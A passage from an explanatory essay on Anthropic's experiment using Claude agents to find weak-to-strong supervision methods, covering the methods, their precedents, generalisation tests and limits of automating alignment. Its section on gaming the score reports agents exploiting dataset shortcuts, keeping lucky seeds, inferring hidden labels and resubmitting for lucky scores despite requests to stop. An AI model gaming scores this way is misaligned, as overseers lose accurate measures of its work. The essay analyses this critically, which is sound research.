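*Tempering* comes next. It makes probabilities more or less extreme, usually by dividing the log-odds by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns the 0.73 in the example into 0.62, and a temperature of 0.5 turns it into 0.88. The agent's version sharpens labels that are already fairly certain and softens the rest.

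Finally, the agent trains the student on the new labels and uses its predictions to re-estimate the error rates. It then recalculates the labels and repeats the cycle once more. This alternation between estimating hidden answers and refitting a model to them is called *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard statistical procedure since the 1970s. The finished student answers each test question once, so averaging across models did not contribute to the 0.78.

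Wen and colleagues use this type of method to question the value of research taste. They write that modelling the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but do worse in practice than simply training a model on its own outputs.

### Selecting, ordering and softening the labels

The other three methods keep the teacher's labels or fairly simple replacements for them, and change how the student learns from them.

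*Overlap density*, at 0.75, trains the student on only half the examples. It represents each example by the student's hidden state, so that examples the student treats as similar lie close together. The agent then scores each example on four signals:

- whether a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict its label
- whether its nearest neighbours have the same label
- whether it has many close neighbours
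- whether the teacher is moderately confident, ideally about 89%

The last signal is based on the agent's assumption that a teacher with very high confidence might be using a shortcut, and that one with very low confidence was guessing. The method adds up the four signals with different weights, keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples, and balances the number of A and B labels.

The *MDL curriculum*, at 0.68, is the simplest of the five. The student first trains for two passes on the half of the data that the teacher labelled most confidently. It then trains for three passes on all the data, in steps half as large, so that the less reliable labels do not erase what it learned first. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. The agent assumed that confidently labelled examples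 are more regular and so easier to compress. However, the method never calculates a description length, and the procedure would be the same without the theory.

The first phase closely resembles the human researchers' method of training only on confident labels, which scored no higher than 0.23, so it is surprising that adding a gentle second phase would make such a large difference. The agents may have found better settings, or benefited from testing many variants against the same server.

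The *epiplexity* method, which scored 0.62, first replaces the teacher's labels. It splits the data in two, trains one copy of the student on each half with the teacher's labels, and has each copy label the other half. It then trains another copy on these new labels and records how much the loss on each example falls between the first and last time that copy sees it. The agent treats a large fall as a sign of real structure and a fall near zero as a sign of noise.

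The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their labels. The method moves the other labels towards 0.5, and moves those with the smallest falls the furthest. The label of an example at the 20th percentile moves a quarter of the way, so 0.9 becomes 0.8. The final student trains on all the data with the adjusted labels, in both orders.

The size of the fall in loss is a questionable guide to label quality. If the student's probability for a wrong label rises from 0.1 to 0.7 after repeated exposure, the loss falls by 1.95. If its probability for a correct label rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the loss falls by only 0.17. The method would treat the memorised mistake as more reliable than the correct label. The new labels and the use of both orders may therefore explain much of the 0.62.

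### The unidentified best method

The best of the five published methods scored 0.93, so none of them is the one that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues report testing "our SOTA" (state of the art) idea on maths and code, but they do not name it. SourcePulse's summary of the released code does not identify it either, as it lists only baseline methods.

Anthropic's announcement says that the company later tried the agents' most effective method on a larger model. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing methods and identify it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78. The announcement seems to be wrong, unless a later version of EM posterior reached the agents' best score of 0.97.

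The missing description matters because readers cannot tell how a method works from its PGR. The best method's 0.97 is only slightly above the published method's 0.93, and it may be a variant of that method, perhaps with more seeds or better settings, but it could also work quite differently. Readers can examine the published methods for hidden shortcuts, but these descriptions don't let them check the method behind the headline result.

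### Whether higher scores needed more complicated methods

Agents that can keep submitting results might raise the score by adding one trick after another. Wen and colleagues worried about methods that stack "twenty tricks together", because these are harder to reproduce and more likely to work only on the data used to develop them.

They measured each method's complexity by its lines of code, its lines of pseudocode, and a rating that Claude gave its code. They plotted both line counts on a logarithmic scale. Early in the run, complexity and PGR rose together. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity barely changed.

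This is good evidence that the agents did not simply pile up tricks, but weaker evidence that their methods were general. A short method can exploit a peculiarity of one dataset, and an agent can raise its score without any new code by adjusting settings or trying more random seeds. The logarithmic scale also makes later growth harder to see, because going from 400 to 500 lines looks much smaller than going from 50 to 150. Wen and colleagues point out that the measures may also overstate the methods' complexity, because they count any useless components that the agents' ablations had not removed.

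Of the published methods, the one with the highest score has the most stages, but the MDL curriculum outscored epiplexity even though its procedure is much simpler.

### New ideas and new combinations

A method can be new to a project but already known in the field. *NanoResearch* (2026), a paper on a system for automating research, uses a language model to rate an idea's novelty against given baselines on a ten-point scale. A change of settings scores 1 or 2, a new combination of known components 5 or 6, and a substantively different mechanism 7 or 8. The top scores require a clearly distinct core idea.

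The two best published methods might score 7 or 8 for novelty compared with the four methods in the agents' starting code, because none of those four uses a probe or a noisy channel. A score of 5 or 6 seems fairer when they are compared with the wider literature.

Most parts of the 0.93 method have clear precedents. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022 and found that it averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS to comparisons and rankings, such as ordering product reviews by how favourable they are. That version contrasted "yes" and "no" answers to the same comparison, whereas the agent contrasted the two orders of the replies.

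Earlier work also used parts of the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues cite work from 2010 for testing each random change together with its opposite, and work from 2024 that used evolutionary methods on LoRA parameters. The agent's sequence of ordinary training followed by evolution has a precedent in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which describes a system that trained LoRA adapters on examples and then used an evolution strategy to refine a small part of them for mathematical reasoning.

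The way the agent connected these parts seems to be new. The teacher determines which side of the probe means "better", the probe selects which of the teacher's labels the student sees, and the evolution strategy then rewards consistency without using labels. Each part makes up for something another part lacks. Finding a combination like this and getting it to work is a real contribution, and much human research in machine learning is of the same kind.

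EM posterior follows an even older approach from *weak supervision*, a field that builds training data from unreliable sources. Researchers there have long used a "label model" to estimate how far to trust each source. The agent's main change was to use the student's predictions from before training as the prior and to estimate the teacher's reliability separately for each example.

#### Borrowed names

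Two of the methods share their names with previously published concepts. One is overlap density, which Shin, Cooper and Sala introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) to explain why a student can outperform its teacher. They distinguish between easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. These examples are especially valuable because the teacher can label them correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the same labels. The student can then judge examples that contain only the hard pattern.

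To find these examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside the ones on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only hard patterns. They then search the rest for examples whose representations resemble those of the examples they set aside. The agent's method instead favours examples whose labels are easy to predict from their neighbours, and these examples may contain no hard pattern. The two methods share a name and the aim of choosing better training data, but they measure different things. EleutherAI had already used signals similar to the agent's, from nearest neighbours and simple classifiers, to drop suspicious labels.

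The second, more recent name is "epiplexity", which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues coined in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026). It means the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A text full of random passwords is hard to predict but contains almost nothing to learn, so its epiplexity is low. Working computer code has far more reusable structure. To estimate epiplexity roughly, Finzi and colleagues plot a model's loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level.

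The agent turned this into a measure for single examples and replaced the area with the difference between the first and last loss. This takes much less computation but loses part of the original idea. Finzi and colleagues wanted to separate learnable structure from randomness, and the loss on one repeated example can fall through either learning or memorising.

An agent is very unlikely to have invented the same word independently within a few months. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the term came from the agent's training data, something it read during the run, or the direction people gave it. If it came from the direction, people contributed more to this method than the pseudocode suggests.

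#### "Alien" ideas

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as "very intuitive and simple" and a few as "alien", giving overlap density as an example of an alien idea. The label does not fit overlap density well, because its name and aim come from a paper written by people, each of its four signals is a common tool, and an expert can understand every step. The particular mixture is odd, though, and a human researcher might not have thought it worth trying.

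Wen and colleagues also write that all the methods so far remain understandable and use familiar evidence, such as the consistency of a model's answers and its behaviour during training. But they expect that rewarding future agents only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify, and that research would then consist of raising scores without understanding why they rise. Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science" and adds that such ideas could also be corrupted in ways people would struggle to notice. As a possible remedy, Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training, which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow.

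## How the agents gamed the score

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. Anthropic's researchers wanted PGR to reward only methods that use the weak teacher's labels or the student's own capabilities. Wen and colleagues describe five other ways their agents raised PGR.

| Hack | Where it works | Where the answers really come from | Does it work on new questions? |
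|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the commonest maths answer | Maths | The way the researchers assembled the data | Yes, with similar data |
| Running code to see whether it works | Code | Tests written by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Recognising which model wrote a solution | Code | The track records of those models | Only with the same models |
| Keeping the luckiest random seed | Any testbed | The hidden labels, through the score | Partly |
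| Inferring withheld labels | Any yes-or-no task | The hidden labels, through the score | No |

### Where the line falls

The agent that always chose the most common maths answer relied on a pattern in the dataset. A similar but legitimate method would have been to have the student solve each problem 20 times and use its own most frequent answer, because agreement among those answers would have reflected the student's knowledge.

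Running the code produces excellent labels, but the resulting PGR measures how well Claude tests software. If the student had written the tests, the method would arguably have been legitimate, because it would have used the student's own abilities. Wen and colleagues do not discuss that case.

The researchers had collected the code solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. This variety let an agent sort the solutions by their apparent author and work out which groups were mostly correct. Wen and colleagues do not explain how the agent identified those groups. If it used the teacher's labels, the method would technically follow the rule, but the student would still have learned which models' solutions to trust without learning how to judge code.

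Picking a lucky seed is harder to classify. An agent trained many copies of the student that differed only in their random seed and kept the one with the highest score. In an extreme case, it then used that copy to train the next generation and repeated the process. Each training run is legitimate by itself, but choosing between them depends on the hidden labels. Some seeds produce better students, so part of the improvement is real. The rest is luck with these test questions and disappears on new ones. The method that scored 0.93 also used 16 seeds, but it averaged the students' answers, which requires no hidden labels.

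The agents inferred withheld labels from changes in the score, which breaks the rule however it is interpreted. They did this for the five test questions on which their predictions were least certain. In the invented example with a gap of 400 questions, correcting five answers would add at most 0.0125 to PGR.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes breaking the rules from corrupting the final measurement, which helps in judging the damage. Some of those agents broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on a separate hidden test, while the best rule-following agent scored 0.7695. The forbidden data improved their models, and the final measurement remained sound because no agent had seen the hidden test.

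The maths and code shortcuts in Anthropic's experiment are similar. The predictions were accurate, so PGR correctly measured something the researchers did not care about. Seed selection and label inference make the measurement itself inaccurate, because the score overstates how well the student will do on new questions.

### How a test set becomes a validation set

Machine learning researchers often set aside a *validation set* to choose between versions of a model, and keep the test set for measuring the chosen version at the end. If they used the same questions for both, they would favour versions that happened to suit those questions, and the final score would be too high.

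The agents could submit unlimited predictions, and they used the scores to decide which ideas to keep, combine or abandon. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "essentially our test set is a validation set".

Even a well-behaved agent uses the test set to make a choice when it tries two legitimate ideas and keeps the one that scores better. Seed selection is the extreme case, because the versions differ only by chance.

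*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case between these two. An agent running on the model GLM-5.2 had built legitimate classifiers, then called the grader 128 times while adjusting their thresholds for a positive answer, and kept the ones that did best on the hidden test. The study concludes that the agent's lead over the best earlier result was "largely manufactured", although an automated judge had marked the submission as valid.

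### The best of many scores

Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.80, and each measured score includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the same as in the invented test of 2,000 questions. Most scores will fall between 0.70 and 0.90, but the highest will be about 0.925 on average. Reporting only the highest score would therefore overstate that method's PGR by about 0.125 on average.

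| Number of equally good methods | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examines a public ranking of chat models, uses the approximation σ√(2 ln *N*) for *N* entries with noise σ. For 100 entries and noise of 0.05, this gives 0.15, which is somewhat too high because the formula is accurate only for extremely large *N*.

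Real submissions differ from this example because the server scores them all on the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy comparisons, every student's score rises, so this luck does not help any one of them win. When the scores of any two methods have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Suppose the 100 students each answer 79.4% of the 2,000 questions correctly, and any two of them disagree on 200 questions. The correlation is then about 0.7, and the overstatement falls from 0.125 to about 0.07.

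Real methods also differ in quality. If one is far better than the others, it will win regardless of the noise, and its score will be inflated only slightly, if at all.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the combined effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted the same 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. If the models had been equally good and their noise independent, the overestimate would have been nearly 5 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

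Small increases in a top score are therefore weak evidence of progress. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Anthropic's graph likewise shows the best PGR so far, so some of its smaller increases may also be luck.

#### When each submission depends on the last

Xu and colleagues assume a fixed set of models, but Anthropic's agents chose each submission based on earlier scores, which can make the overstatement much larger. For yes-or-no predictions, the overstatement from *k* such submissions on *n* test questions can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). At that rate, going from 100 submissions to 1,000 would roughly triple it. In the example with independent noise, the same change raises the overstatement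 by less than a third.

This is the worst case, in which someone designs the submissions to extract information from the leaderboard. An agent that mostly tries to train better students should extract far less, but the agents that inferred labels were already extracting information deliberately.

Rounding PGR to the nearest 0.05 would not stop a systematic attack of this type. *The Ladder* (2015), a study of machine learning competitions, proves that such an attack still works when the leaderboard rounds accuracy to steps of 1/√*n* or finer. For 2,000 questions, that is 2.2 percentage points, or 0.11 of PGR in the invented example, which is coarser than 0.05.

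### Agents that play the lottery

Later experiments show that agents readily exploit noisy scores. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact describes a task in which Claude agents had to teach a model invented concepts without making it less coherent. One agent decided that the differences among its best scores were mostly noise, and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. When the researchers questioned a copy of this agent, the copy said that the final ranking would count only its highest score, and that without the competition it would "stop the lottery-ticket phase much earlier".

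In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that language models would grade. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, and all of them began to resubmit it, hoping for a higher score. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

The researchers tried to stop the resubmitting by asking for new ideas, changing the weights in the score, and supplying a draft of their own, but the agents went back to it each time. Arcadia Impact points out that these requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, and the agents prioritised the original. A second run with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result.

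Getting a high score by luck takes more work on Anthropic's server, which compares answers with fixed labels and so gives identical predictions the same score every time. An agent has to train another student for each new chance at a higher score. However, the nine agents had time for at least 400 training runs.

Chen and colleagues found the same habit in their August experiments. Of 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 were attempts to rerun an unchanged method until noise produced a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, which no other kind of cheating did. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that selection inflates honest results. They call their agents' best score on each problem "biased upwards" because it was the highest of roughly 150.

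### Limits and patches

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

That result is understandable because several of the hacks hardly need the server. An agent can run code or count maths answers without submitting anything until the end. A limit of ten submissions would also deprive honest agents of the frequent feedback that made the problem suitable for automation.

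None of the five authors predicted any of the hacks. When they discovered one, they patched the environment, and the agents then found others. This is a poor record, since the team had tried hard to make the testbeds resistant to cheating and two of the hacks were of a known kind. Eleven years earlier, *The Ladder* had analysed how competitors can exploit repeated scoring. The shortcuts in the maths and code data were much harder to foresee.

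Clearer instructions might reduce this gaming. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an experiment with 13 agents and 34 tasks that recorded 403 exploitative runs. Stronger models exploited the tasks more often, but explicitly telling agents not to use the public labels mostly stopped them. Neither of Anthropic's accounts explains whether its nine agents were told to avoid particular methods. If they were not, an agent that picked the best of many seeds was doing what the server allowed, and "cheating" may be too strong a word.

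Agents also differ in how literally they pursue a score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two leading agents the same unsupervised task on recordings of Quran recitation. In every run, one agent kept to general solutions, even when this lowered its performance, while the other memorised the examples that determined its score. The paper warns that reporting only the final score will favour whichever agent games it more. Anthropic's nine agents all used the same model, but a team that keeps its highest-scoring methods can still favour gamed ones.

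### How far this affects the 0.97

Anthropic writes that the hacks do not invalidate its results because "we detected and disqualified these entries". This statement directly follows two examples, choosing the most common maths answer and running tests on code. Anthropic does not explain how it found the entries, how many there were, or whether it screened the chat submissions for seed selection and label inference. Wen and colleagues describe both seed selection and label inference but do not mention disqualifying any entries.

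Wen and colleagues chose the chat testbed for its resistance to hacking, and it does rule out counting answers and running code. Agents could conceivably still game the score by recognising which model wrote a reply, since the replies in HelpSteer3 came from 17 language models of varying quality, but the researchers do not report this. The out-of-distribution tests would not necessarily expose such a shortcut, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also did well on those tests.

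The two hacks that use the server are also possible on the chat testbed, as they are on any yes-or-no task with unlimited scoring. Reading the final method may not reveal them, because the code for a student with a lucky seed looks the same as the code for any other student. A reviewer would have to examine the log of submissions, as Chen and colleagues did in August by having a language model read every agent's full record. Disqualifying a gamed result may also come too late, because other agents could already have found it on the forum and built on it.

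Even so, these hacks are unlikely to explain most of the 0.74 gap in PGR between 0.23 and 0.97. With the noise in the invented example, picking the best of 100 equally good methods would add 0.07 to 0.125 to PGR. An agent would have had to correct 296 answers to close the gap by inferring labels, but the reported cases involved five. The published method that scored 0.93 has no step that uses the hidden labels, although an agent may have tuned the method's settings against the server.

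All of this is consistent with a true PGR of around 0.9 on new chat comparisons, but that figure is only a rough guess because Wen and colleagues do not report the size of the gap or the number of submissions. The true PGR of the 0.97 method is even less certain because they have not identified the method. They could largely settle the question by retraining it with fresh seeds and scoring it once on chat comparisons that no agent had submitted answers to. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports such a test.

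## Whether the methods worked on other data and larger models

Anthropic's team tested the methods on new examples from the sources used to develop them, on data from other sources, on a different task, and on a much larger model. Each of these tests is usually harder to pass than the one before, but the first two were part of the score that guided the agents' search.

| What was new | Test | Did the agents see scores on it during the search? | Result |
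|---|---|---|---|
| The examples | Other comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Yes | PGR of 0.97, combined with the next row |
| The source | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | Yes | Included in the 0.97 |
| The task | Maths and code verification | No | PGR of 0.94 and 0.47 for the best method |
| The model, along with the data | Claude Sonnet 4 on a chat helpfulness dataset | No | A gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

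### New chat comparisons

Wen and colleagues write that the agents' ideas "generalize well to the held-out chat preference test data". The students did not train on those comparisons, so they must have learned something that applies beyond their training examples. But the agents also used this test as their validation set, so the winning method's score of 0.97 probably overstates how well it would do on further comparisons. Wen and colleagues also don't report separate scores for the familiar and new sources, so we can't tell whether the method did better on one than the other.

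Reusing a test this way often does less damage than the theoretical worst case. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed models on eight datasets, one of them for reward modelling, while receiving scores from a validation set. A fresh agent then rebuilt each result from the training data and a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A description that short can carry very little information about individual validation questions, so most of the improvement had to be real.

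The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data, and fresh agents could not reproduce that advantage from a short description. Anthropic's agents worked under conditions between these two. They could not read the labels, but some inferred labels from the scores or kept the random seed that happened to score best. An inexpensive test would be to give a fresh agent a brief description of the method that scored 0.97, but no access to the server, and see how much of the score it could reproduce.

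Anthropic could have avoided much of the uncertainty by dividing its data differently. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Meta that uses 80% of the available labelled data for training, 10% for scoring ideas during the search, and 10% only for choosing the final solution. That solution is then scored on a separate test set, and the agents never see those scores. Under this setup, performance kept improving over longer searches, and the team concluded that the "overfitting" in earlier studies came from noisy evaluation, not from memorised data. If Anthropic had kept some chat comparisons off its server, it could have reported a clean score for both new examples and new sources.

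### From chat to maths and code

For a harder test, Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found using chat data and applied them to the maths and code testbeds. They trained a new teacher and student on each testbed's own data, so a high score means that the method works on another subject, not that a student trained on chat comparisons can also check a proof. The researchers could adjust settings, such as the size of the training steps, but could not add or remove any part of a method.

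The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Anthropic describes the code score as double the human baseline, which puts that baseline at about 0.23. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Anthropic gives no figure for the second method's code result, but it was presumably a PGR below 0, meaning the student was less accurate than its teacher.

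The method's score of 0.94 on maths is the experiment's best evidence that the agents found something general. They developed the method on chat comparisons, so they could not have fitted it to the maths questions. It is also unlikely to rely on choosing the most common answer, the shortcut that spoiled the maths testbed, because chat comparisons have no equivalent of a most common answer.

The score still benefited from some tuning. Wen and colleagues do not say which questions they used to judge the method's settings or how many settings they tried. The out-of-distribution part of the maths test is also narrow. The 2024 and 2025 AIME contain only 60 problems in total, and collecting many solutions to each problem does not make the problems more varied.

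Two methods give little basis for estimating how often an agent's idea will transfer. Anthropic calls these the two highest-performing methods, but Wen and colleagues call them "two representative ideas". Neither account gives maths or code scores for any other method.

#### Why the second method failed on code

Wen and colleagues say the method failed because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

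In the earlier example, the teacher was right 65% of the time, the student was right 70% of the time, and 81% of their shared answers were correct. If the student were right only 52% of the time, the figure would fall to 67%. A method that kept only the shared answers would then discard half the data and barely improve the labels.

A method that replaces the teacher's labels can do more harm than one that discards them. For example, if the untrained student tends to rate any tidy-looking program as correct, the method may replace the teacher's correct label for a faulty program with a wrong one. A student trained on the altered labels could easily end up worse than its teacher.

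Wen and colleagues do not name the second method. Of the five they published, EM posterior fits the description best, because it initially estimates which reply is better from the student's untrained answers. But it scored 0.78 on chat, well below another published method's 0.93, so it would not be the second-best. They do not name the best method either, so its drop from 0.94 to 0.47 is hard to explain. That method may also depend on the student's weak guesses, but to a lesser extent.

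### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

In the last test, which was the closest to practical use, Wen and colleagues applied EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in May 2025. They used the company's production training systems and a dataset of chat helpfulness preferences. The best configuration they tried improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

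Because 0.5 was the highest of several results, the true effect is probably smaller. The figure is also not a PGR, and readers cannot calculate what share of the gap the method closed because Wen and colleagues do not report the teacher's performance or the ceiling. If the points are percentage points of accuracy, 0.5 would be 10% of a 5-point gap but 2.5% of a 20-point gap.

The method may still have a small benefit, since confirming one takes a very large test. If the models trained with and without the method disagreed on 10% of questions, the test would need about 16,000 questions for a difference of 0.5 percentage points to reach two standard errors. A small improvement would still be disappointing for a method that had closed 78% of the gap between the Qwen models.

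#### Weak preference signals

EM posterior uses which reply the untrained model prefers, and how strongly. To measure this, the team asked the model to answer with a single token, A or B, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two. On the production data, the differences were too small to correct the labels meaningfully.

The earlier example of Bayes' rule helps to explain why small differences are a problem. There, the untrained model gave A a probability of 0.8, which was enough to overrule an unreliable teacher that said B. If the model had given A only 0.52, the result with the same teacher would have been

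(0.52 × 0.4) / (0.52 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42.

That is almost the same as the 0.40 the method would reach without any input from the model. The resulting label still agrees with the teacher's, so the procedure does little more than train on softened versions of the teacher's labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, and that the method has no fundamental flaw. A model may judge two replies well after writing out its reasoning but show little preference when it has to answer immediately. The researchers did not try letting Sonnet 4 reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to the text of each reply, and they tested only one of the agents' ideas.

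Their explanation is plausible, especially since the second method failed on code for a similar reason, but it remains a guess until someone repeats the test with a better way of measuring the model's preferences. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the result does not show that size was the problem. Running the method on the original chat data with progressively larger Qwen models would have isolated the effect of size.

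#### Which method Anthropic tested

Others have repeated the announcement's apparent mistake of calling EM posterior the agents' "most effective" method. The Decoder reports that the "winning method" brought no significant improvement, and its headline says the results "vanished in production". Under the label "Doesn't generalize", Clark also writes that the researchers applied the most effective method.

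Nobody has reported how the agents' best method, which reached 0.97, performs on a production model, unless that method was a later version of EM posterior. The Sonnet 4 result is evidence against one weaker method in one configuration. Clark's label is too broad even for the evidence in the same newsletter, which includes the 0.94 result on maths.

The higher-scoring methods may be less practical for a large model. The published method that scored 0.93 needs 16 trained students to answer each question, while EM posterior needs only one. Wen and colleagues do not explain why they chose EM posterior, but they mention that efficient use of hardware and compatibility with existing systems, which PGR does not measure, matter in production.

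They also warn that a search on small models may find the wrong methods for large ones. Reinforcement learning and teaching the student through examples in its prompt both mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that searched directly on a large model might therefore find something better, but it would get far fewer attempts for the same money.

### What out-of-distribution tests can miss

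Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in Anthropic's maths and code datasets also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests. The same patterns held in the new data, so the tests did not catch these shortcuts.

This is less surprising given how the team built the tests. The out-of-distribution code test used harder problems from the same collection, and running a program reveals its faults whether the problem is hard or easy. The maths problems came from a different source, but the most common answer can still be the right one. Changing the problems does not remove a pattern that comes from how researchers collect and label the solutions.

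The chat test is stronger in this respect because other research groups built RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 with different procedures from HelpSteer's. However, the agents received scores on it throughout the search. None of the three testbeds therefore had an out-of-distribution test that was both independently built and unseen by the agents.

In Anthropic's tests on the Qwen models, the teacher always labelled data from the same sources it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines what happens when the teacher has to label unfamiliar data. In an experiment with ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added defects such as blur and noise, students trained by the standard method did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 types of defect. People judging superhuman work would often face unfamiliar data too, and the agents' scores do not show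 whether their methods would work better than the standard one in those cases.

Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents search for methods on several datasets and subjects at once, and that researchers then test the methods on new datasets. A trick that works on only one dataset would raise a combined score much less than a score on that dataset alone. The August study supports the first recommendation. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

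An agent that trains a student on three datasets for every idea can try only about a third as many ideas. Using more datasets also would not eliminate shortcuts that work on all of them, such as picking lucky seeds. The new datasets should ideally come from people who did not build the old ones, so that they do not share hidden patterns. Researchers also need a new dataset for each round of work, because a dataset becomes another validation set once they use its results to improve the methods.

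## Which alignment problems can be automated this way

Agents can search for methods as they did in April only if each attempt can be scored quickly and with few resources. Wen and colleagues call such problems *outcome-gradable*. Many alignment problems can't be scored this way, and researchers disagree about whether agents can be trusted with them.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

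In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The distinction, which comes from a 2024 essay by Leike, is a matter of degree.

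Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People would struggle to define what makes a picture show a bus, but they can recognise a bus in a picture. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give two examples from alignment. One is deciding what tests on weaker, safer models imply about a powerful model. The other is combining many uncertain studies into one estimate of whether a new model is safe.

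In the April experiment, the nine agents had a crisp problem, because a server scored every attempt by its PGR. The human researchers had to make the fuzzier judgements about whether an experiment on two small models is informative about supervising superhuman ones, and whether each high-scoring method was legitimate. They could not use PGR to answer either question. For example, the agent that always chose the most common maths answer scored well, and a person had to recognise that its method missed the point.

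In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike counts scalable oversight among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable, thanks to PGR. Chen and colleagues list it among the hard-to-supervise tasks. Both can be right, because PGR is a clearly defined proxy for the full problem of overseeing superhuman models, which is itself hard to supervise.

Leike names other areas with usable scores. Automated auditing measures how well aligned a commercial model is by having one model try to provoke it into misbehaving and another judge the conversation. Automated attacks can test *control*, the safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers. Where no score exists, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. That could make many more problems outcome-gradable, but each rubric would be another stand-in for the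 real goal.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for automating alignment research rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents can improve any score that reliably measures success.
2. Better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge fuzzier work.
3. The bottleneck in alignment research will therefore move from ideas to evaluation.

The April result supports the claim about reliable scores, but only for one problem. The claim also depends heavily on the scores being reliable. Wen and colleagues say researchers need metrics that agents can optimize "without overfitting", and their own metric needed repeated patches.

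Wen and colleagues call the step to fuzzier work *bootstrapping*. Anthropic gives the example of planning a research project. Suppose people rate several thousand project plans and misjudge many of them. A model trained on those ratings in the ordinary way might learn people's mistakes along with their good judgements. A good weak-to-strong method would bring out the model's own, better sense of which plans are sound. Developers could use that model to score new plans, and agents could then hill-climb on its scores.

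This would require a method that transfers from chat comparisons to judgements about research, and a model that already has better judgement for the method to elicit. The evidence so far is limited. The agents' best method recovered about half of the gap on code, and another of their methods did not clearly improve Claude Sonnet 4. In January, Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels do not benefit from reasoning, which would leave the techniques little to improve.

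Researchers would also have difficulty telling whether bootstrapping had worked, because calculating PGR requires correct answers and a fuzzy task may have none. They could test the new judge on old projects whose outcomes they know, but they would need it most for projects unlike any before.

The conclusion that evaluation is becoming the bottleneck does not depend entirely on bootstrapping. If agents can propose and test hundreds of ideas for $18,000, a laboratory with a good metric is unlikely to run short of ideas. Wen and colleagues say that the bottleneck "is moving" to designing evaluations, while Anthropic says in its announcement only that it "could" move there. If bootstrapping fails, evaluation will limit work on fuzzy problems even more, because researchers will have no good way to score the agents' work.

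### Volume in place of research taste

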